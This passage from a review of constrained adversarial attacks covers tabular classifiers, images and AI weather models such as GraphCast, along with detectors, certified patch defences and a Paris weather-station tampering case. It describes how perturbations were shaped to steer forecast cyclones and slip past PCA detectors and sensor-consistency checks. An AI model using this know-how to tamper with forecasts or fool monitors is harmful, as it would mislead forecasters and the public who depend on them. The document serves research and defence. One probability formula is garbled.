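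Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, reached high success rates with gradients by using an augmented Lagrangian, which combines Lagrange multipliers with squared penalties. Each relation has its own multiplier and penalty weight, and the weight grows when the perturbation breaks that relation. The table gives the share of inputs for which each attack fooled the classifier and satisfied the rules. CAPx is the new attack, and the last two columns allow more iterations and a larger population for MoEvA2:

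| Data | Ordinary PGD | MoEvA2 | CAPx | MoEvA2, longer | CAPx, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Medical devices | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

With the longer search, MoEvA2 matched CAPx on most datasets and beat it on loans, so CAPx's main advantage is speed. Each CAPx step took 5 to 8 milliseconds on the last four datasets, compared with more than 550 for MoEvA2.

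PGD's low rates may mean that it rarely fooled the classifiers, or that it often fooled them with inputs that broke a rule. The comparison does not separate these cases, so it cannot show how much the relations themselves weaken an attack.

Nishad and colleagues also tried to find one perturbation that works on every input. Success fell to 2.9% on loans and 49.6% on water treatment. The nonlinear rules for loans may explain part of the difference. If adding a perturbation to one valid input preserves a linear equation, adding it to any other valid input does too, but this is not true of a nonlinear rule such as z = xy. With inputs written as (x, y, z), adding (1, 0, 3) to (2, 3, 6) gives (3, 3, 9), which is valid, but adding it to (2, 5, 10) gives (3, 5, 13), which breaks the rule because z should be 15.

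Some physical constraints depend on the starting state more than others, which matters for an attacker who must prepare a perturbation before that state exists. The balance between wind and pressure is approximately linear, so a balanced perturbation stays roughly balanced whatever state it is added to. The limit on water vapour rises steeply with temperature, so a change in humidity that is possible on a warm day may be impossible on a cold one.

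### Learning the rules from data

There may be no full list of rules for a complicated system. *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules from example records, as combinations of values that must not occur. If an adversarial input breaks these rules, the attack uses a logic solver to change it into one that complies. In tests on three datasets, this attack produced valid misclassified inputs more often than PGD, CPGD and MoEvA2, and with smaller changes to the input.

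Nishad and colleagues instead learn linear relations by looking for a vector c whose product with every normal row is close to zero. For the sensors, (1, 1, −1) would work, because x + y − (x + y) = 0. In the water-treatment data, the average product was about 17 times as large for abnormal readings as for normal ones, so the learned rule captures something about how the plant behaves.

However, the rule is weak. Nishad and colleagues suggest choosing c, for example, by adding up all the relations they find, which lets errors cancel. If one relation is off by 2 and another by −2, their sum is still zero. The rule as written also sets only an upper limit on the product, so a large negative violation would pass. This learned rule was the only relation used in the tests on the two water plants, so an attack that satisfied it might still have violated the plant's actual physics.

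*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tests whether a detector with many learned rules catches an attacker who can falsify only some sensors, since the false readings should contradict the genuine ones. The detector normally flagged 47% of abnormal readings. When the attacker controlled 4 of the 43 sensors, random noise failed to hide the abnormal readings because it broke the rules about how readings change over time, but two other ways of falsifying the same sensors cut detection to 1.4%. The detector can catch a false reading by comparing it with genuine ones only if a rule connects those sensors and is precise enough for the false reading to break it.

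### Altered weather states

The attack on GraphCast in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* changes wind, pressure, temperature and geopotential together, by up to three standard deviations each. Near-surface winds and sea-level pressure stayed within the range of real data from 285 cyclones, but geopotential did not. When geopotential is converted to height, the 500 hPa pressure level rose to as much as 6,460 m, compared with a maximum of 6,030 m in the real data, and the 300 hPa level reached 10,640 m, compared with 9,870 m. These excesses equal 27% and 36% of the full range of real heights at the two levels, though the paper calls them slight.

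The two heights also imply an average temperature for the air between them, because pressure levels move apart as that air warms, by about 15 m per kelvin for these two. Where the 300 hPa level was at its highest, the 500 hPa level was no higher than 6,460 m, so at least 4,180 m separated them. The air in between would have to average about 7 °C. The same calculation with the highest real values gives −16 °C. Either the altered temperatures disagreed with the heights, or they agreed and were more than 20 K too warm.

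Forecasts made from an altered state can also look wrong. Froelich and Engelke successfully steered cyclones in GraphCast forecasts, but the cyclones had unrealistic gradients. Real cyclones have steep gradients, and the attacks made the forecasts blurrier.

AI weather models already tend to blur small features, because they learn to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to be in either of two cells. Forecasting (10, 0) gives an average squared error of 100, while forecasting (5, 5) gives only 50, even though no such weather will occur. The attacks worsened the blurring even in a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned to represent small features better.

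This is evidence more about the second kind of plausibility, what a cyclone normally looks like, than about agreement between variables, because wind and geopotential can remain in balance if both blur. Froelich and Engelke's conference abstract gives no measurements. Unattacked forecasts are blurry too, so a meteorologist might not take extra blurring as a sign of tampering.

### A model does not check its input

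An AI weather model calculates a forecast from whatever numbers it receives. In one experiment, *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* filled all 73 of FourCastNetv2's input variables with random numbers on roughly the same scale as real data. No physical check would accept such a state, yet within 84 hours the model was forecasting smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure for all four random distributions tested.

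The forecasts still contained physical errors. Relative humidity formed coherent patterns but kept some of the negative values from the starting state. Surface pressure stayed mostly random. Over the ocean, surface pressure and sea-level pressure should be almost identical, so a smooth map of one is inconsistent with a random map of the other, even if every value on both maps is possible.

FourCastNetv2 was much less tolerant of noise with a nonzero average, which made its forecasts diverge completely within a few steps. The researchers suspect that such noise shifts the input away from the averages the model uses to standardise it. Even the smallest shift was large, at 2% of a variable's mean. For sea-level pressure, that is about 20 hPa everywhere, more than its usual standard deviation. Because the model produced coherent maps from random numbers but failed on a shifted version of real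 weather, its reaction is a poor guide to whether an input is physically possible.

The main objection to requiring attacks to be physically consistent is that the model will also run on an inconsistent state, so consistency helps the attacker only if someone checks for it. Studies of tabular data count every rule-breaking input as a failure, which assumes that someone always checks.

In weather forecasting, whether false data keep the physical relations between variables depends on where the data enter. False observations must first pass quality control. Assimilation may then restore some of the relations. Many assimilation systems use the balance between wind and pressure to spread the effect of one observation to other variables, so a false pressure reading changes the wind as well. The resulting grid may be more consistent than the readings, but it will differ from the one the attacker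 computed.

The published attacks bypass both steps by changing the finished grid. A physics-based model started from an unbalanced grid would produce fast waves as wind and pressure adjusted to each other, and these waves could alert a forecaster. The AI model FourCastNetv2 smoothed away most of its random input. A centre that runs only an AI model would therefore need a separate check on the finished grid.

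The FourCastNetv2 researchers suggest forcing variables such as relative humidity back into their physical range as a simple safeguard. This would remove impossible values, but it would also remove evidence of tampering unless the centre recorded the violations first. It would not detect or correct a pressure map that is inconsistent with the wind.

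## How well people, checks and defences catch constrained attacks

Many image attacks use an ℓp budget to keep changes too small for people to notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with a norm. By its account, about half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none offered evidence that norms match human perception. Experiments with people suggest that norms match perception poorly.

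### What people notice in pictures

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label small pictures. Each person labelled 25 pictures from one of three sets. One set was unaltered, one had changes meant to fool only a classifier, and one had changes of about the same size meant to fool people too. The table shows how often people gave the correct label, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

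| Size of the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Meant to fool the classifier | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: just under 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand to fool people, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in each. People then read the wrong digit almost every time, and were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals. So a picture can look different even when the change to it has a small norm.

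A small norm isn't necessary either. Sharif and colleagues point to two pictures that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. Both still look like the originals, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each changed. Similarly, moving a weather front by one grid point would change many values on a temperature map by a large amount, but the map would look just as natural.

The 97% in the table measures correct labels, not whether people noticed the changes. Someone can see stray specks around a seven and still read it as a seven. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels are only an indirect measure of similarity.

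Sen and colleagues directly measured how strong a change must be before people notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time until they could just see it. Each step changed the affected values by 1 on the 0–255 scale, except in the trials that used real attacks. The researchers checked attention in four extra trials by making the picture suddenly very noisy at step 20. They analysed only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who responded within two steps of that point in all four trials.

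If a perturbation changes s values by a each, its size is

‖δ‖p = a · s^(1/p)

Two perturbations that change the same number of values should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever p is. They did not:

| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Median change when people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red in 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
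| Panda | Red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours in 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | A central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

People look at a cat's eyes, so they noticed changes there sooner. The last two rows are the most relevant to smoothness. The change to the whole picture affected almost nine times as many values as the square, yet it had to be stronger before people noticed it. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white panda. This is some of the best human evidence for Arif and colleagues' argument that hard edges reveal tampering, although it comes from one photograph rather than from weather maps.

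The panda example also seems to support channel sparsity, because changes to red alone were harder to see than the same number of changes spread over three colours. But this result may not carry over to weather data, because a screen blends the three colours into one picture, while a meteorologist can look at temperature, wind and pressure on separate maps.

Spreading a change thinly helped to hide it. For a fast gradient sign attack on the panda, the median total change when participants noticed it was about 1.07 million, or roughly 4 per value. For the 96 scattered pixels it was 8,928, about 120 times less. This is consistent with the argument for making a small change everywhere, but participants could return to the original picture whenever they wanted. A meteorologist who cannot do that might miss much larger changes.

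Better measures of visibility are hard to find. In Sen and colleagues' data, the ℓ3 norm matched human judgement best, but still poorly. Structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, also has problems. Sharif and colleagues found that a portrait scored 0.95 out of 1 when compared with a version showing another person's face, but only 0.87 when compared with a noisy copy.

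People seem to agree about which altered pictures look most like the original. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five pictures closest to an original from up to 20 altered versions. Their choices were consistent but differed from a ranking by ℓ1 distance. An attacker or defender could therefore learn more about how visible a change is by asking a few people than by choosing another norm.

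Combining several constraints rules out more of the changes that people would notice, but it also rules out every change that people would miss if any one of the constraints excludes it. Any ℓp budget, for example, excludes small shifts that people would miss. A defender who prepares only for attacks that satisfy all the constraints will overlook those changes.

### Sparse changes can be obvious

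Whether people see a sparse change depends on its strength and position. Many participants in Sen and colleagues' study never noticed a change to a single pixel's red value, even when that value moved by half its full range. But changing 35 pixels of a digit was enough to turn it into a different digit. The patches by Karmon and colleagues covered only 2% of a photograph, but anyone looking could see them.

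Attackers who alter a physical scene have even more reason to make their changes obvious. Huang and Ling (2020) explain in *SPAA* that faint patterns get lost in sensor noise, lens distortion and the camera's processing, so most physical attacks use strong, artificial-looking patterns. Their attack projects light onto the scene, and to keep that light faint, they train a neural network to simulate the path from projector to camera and include it in the optimisation. In one example, the projection made a classifier label a football as a table lamp with a probability of 63%.

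Someone who falsifies weather observations has a similar problem, because faint changes might not survive data assimilation unless the attacker can predict its effects.

### Turning the constraint against the attacker

A defender who knows that an attack is confined to one patch can cover parts of the picture and compare the labels the model then gives. *Minority Reports Defense*, the source of some of the patch results above, uses this idea.

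In a 6×6 grid, an attacker can alter one 2×2 patch of cells. The defender covers a 3×3 square and runs the classifier to get a label, then repeats this with the square starting at each combination of rows 1, 3 and 4 and columns 1, 3 and 4. At least one of these nine positions covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For example, if the patch is in rows 2–3 and columns 5–6, only the square over rows 1–3 and columns 4–6 covers it completely.

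Suppose the picture shows a dog and the patch makes the classifier answer "cat" in the other eight positions. A simple vote would give the wrong label by eight to one. The defender therefore tests each minority answer by keeping its square in place and adding a second square, again in nine positions:

1. The square that produced "dog" already hides the patch, so all nine answers are "dog" and the defender accepts that label.
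2. If "cat" had been the minority answer instead, one of the nine second squares would have hidden the patch and brought back "dog". The answers would have disagreed, so the defender would have rejected "cat" and kept the majority label.

This procedure always gives the right label if the classifier recognises the clean picture when any one or two of the nine squares cover it, which makes 9 + 36 = 45 covered versions. The defender can check these without knowing anything about the attack. If all 45 pass, the guarantee holds for every patch of that size, whatever its position and content.

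PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2021, works this way. It guaranteed the correct label for about 62% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Without a patch, it labelled about 84% correctly, so it could not rule out a successful attack on roughly a quarter of those.

Sparse changes can be anywhere, so covering one square does not help. The defender can instead hide most pixels at random, ask for a label, and repeat this many times. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, the attacker can change 5, and each random sample keeps 50. The chance that a sample contains none of the changed pixels is

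(995/1000 choose 50 ratio) ≈ 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

so the attack can affect at most 23% of the samples. If the classifier labels more than 73% of the clean samples correctly, it will still label more than half of the altered ones correctly, and the right label wins the vote. With 14 changed pixels, more than half of the samples contain at least one of them, so no guarantee is possible. Levine and Feizi used this method in 2019 to protect more than half of a set of handwritten digits against changes to any eight pixels.

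Both guarantees depend on the constraint, so they don't cover an attack like the one by Imgrund and colleagues, which alters nearly every value and leaves no clean area for the defence to use. An attacker who confines the changes to make them less visible also makes this kind of defence possible.

A forecasting centre could borrow the idea by replacing one region of the starting state with values from its latest short-range forecast and running the model again. If a predicted storm depended entirely on values from one distant region, the centre would have reason to check them. But this would not prove anything, because weather can depend on distant regions and a forecast has no single label to compare across runs.

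### Detecting attacks on cyclone forecasts

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* directly tests whether a detector can spot altered weather data. Its method, Cyc-Attack, steers the cyclone tracks that the program TempestExtremes finds in GraphCast's forecasts. The attack uses versions of both smoothness and localisation: it smooths its gradients and makes weaker changes far from the original and target tracks.

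The detector uses PCA, like one of the detectors tested against FABLE. It rebuilds each starting state from the main patterns in ordinary ones and measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Suppose two neighbouring values are always equal in ordinary data. The detector can rebuild both (5, 5) and (6, 6) perfectly, so it misses a change that raises both values by the same amount. It rebuilds (6, 4) as (5, 5), which leaves an error it can detect. Smooth changes that resemble ordinary patterns are therefore harder for it to catch.

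The researchers tested it on attacks involving ten major storms, with three thresholds based on ordinary cyclone data. They also built a second version that gives more weight to the variables that Cyc-Attack disturbs most. It learned these weights from nine storms and was then tried on the tenth:

| Ordinary inputs above the threshold | Cyc-Attack inputs caught | Caught after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
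| 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 2% | 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

The original detector caught every input altered by ALA, the rival attack from the FABLE tests, at all three thresholds. ALA changed the input almost nine times as much as Cyc-Attack did, which partly explains why it was easier to detect. Because the detector squares the errors, ALA would have added roughly 75 times as much error if the two perturbations had had the same shape, but it added more than 500 times as much. This suggests that the shape of Cyc-Attack's changes also helped to hide them, but a proper test would compare perturbations of equal size.

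The reweighted detector raised no false alarms on the ten clean inputs, but even a detector that flagged a quarter of all clean inputs would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. At the strictest threshold it missed all ten attacks, which means that about 1% of ordinary cyclone inputs looked more suspicious than any of the altered ones. At the middle threshold, a centre that issues two forecasts a day would get a false alarm about every 25 days if its daily data behaved like the cyclone data.

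The improvement also applies only to an attack the detector was trained to recognise. Detectors tuned to known attacks have often failed against attackers who know about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors in a separate 2017 paper.

An attack that is hard to detect in the input may still be noticeable in the forecast. In an attack meant to move Hurricane Zeta's track by an average of 755 km, the original storm vanished from the forecast and no storm appeared on the target track. A meteorologist who could see the storm on satellite images would probably question that forecast. The attack worked better with a target about 240 km away, which is also a less suspicious change.

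Comparing forecasts from different models may not expose such an attack, because the perturbation may transfer from one model to another. Cyc-Attack computed its gradients on a substitute for TempestExtremes and still fooled the real program, but it did not test transfer between forecasting models, since all its forecasts came from GraphCast. The typhoon perturbation by Pu and colleagues was computed on FuXi and also moved the storm in the physics-based WRF model, so at least some perturbations exploit the sensitivity of the weather itself and not just a flaw in one model.

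### Advice for forecasting centres

Mahendran and colleagues make four recommendations in their white paper for ECMWF, although the views are theirs and not the centre's. They want meteorologists to:

- write voluntary codes of conduct that cover cybersecurity and human oversight
- adopt and evaluate methods for explaining AI forecasts
- keep monitoring and improving their defences against adversarial attacks
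- communicate openly about explanations and security

The codes would be voluntary because the EU AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting. The more practical advice starts with ordinary security, such as limiting access, encrypting satellite data and dividing networks into separate zones. These measures apply whichever constraints an attacker uses. The white paper also recommends red-teaming, in which a team tries to break into the system before a real attacker does. Standard benchmarks for this type of attack do not yet exist, so these exercises are one of the few ways to test a defence.

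Mahendran and colleagues accept that some attacks could pass the monitoring checks they suggest, but argue that the checks still limit what an attacker can do. The chi-square test, for example, limits how much noise an attacker can add unnoticed.

They also suggest combining several models, because a perturbation that works on one may not work on all of them, and a wide spread between their forecasts would signal low confidence. Running one model several times offers less protection. Imgrund and colleagues judged their attack by the median of five GenCast runs, and the attack still produced false extremes.

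Mahendran and colleagues are more cautious about adversarial training. An image classifier should ignore a sticker on a stop sign, but small differences in the atmosphere can decide whether a storm forms, so a weather model should not ignore every small change. They recommend training only on perturbations that expose a specific weakness, where the forecast changes a lot and the real weather would not.

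Explanation methods could help an investigator find which inputs produced a suspicious forecast. But according to the white paper, a small change to the input can completely change the explanation while barely affecting the forecast, so an explanation alone is weak evidence of tampering.

### The temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle

In April 2026, a weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded two strange temperature spikes. The case shows how people discover false weather data in practice, although it involved a physical sensor rather than a perturbation computed to fool an AI model.

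On the evening of 6 April, the temperature rose about 4 °C to 22.5 °C before returning to normal, according to *Polymarket* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The spike on 15 April was sharper. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and started to fall, then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped suddenly around the same time.

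Each spike set the day's highest temperature at the station, and the betting platform Polymarket used that figure to settle bets on the weather in Paris. Bets for the two days totalled about $1.4 million, with more than twice the usual amount on each day. One trader made over $21,000 on 15 April by betting that the maximum would not be 18 °C.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike the same evening, after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C. Traders and independent meteorologists also questioned the readings on a weather forum. One of them, Ruben Hallali, already watched the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the station's data. Ta Nea adds that no neighbouring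 station recorded a similar change.

The readings would have passed several of the checks discussed so far. They involved one place and few variables, and 22 °C is an ordinary temperature for Paris in April. The humidity was also plausible. Warming air by 5 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%, so a heater near the sensor would change both readings together. An attacker who edits a grid has to calculate the matching changes that warming the real air produces automatically.

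The change looked wrong because of its speed and because nothing similar happened nearby. The false data was confined to one station, so it could be checked against data from every neighbouring station.

Kennedy and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed what caused the spikes. Hallali thinks someone probably held a heating device near the sensor, and members of the forum speculated about a battery-powered hairdryer. Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. The April reports name no culprit, and a profitable bet does not prove that the winner touched the sensor. It is also unclear whether one person won on both days. Ta Nea attributes about $34,000 in total winnings to a single user, while Kennedy and colleagues describe the two wins separately.

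People noticed the first spike, but that did not prevent a second one nine days later. According to Ta Nea, Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. On 19 April it switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. Critics said the bets still depended on a single source.
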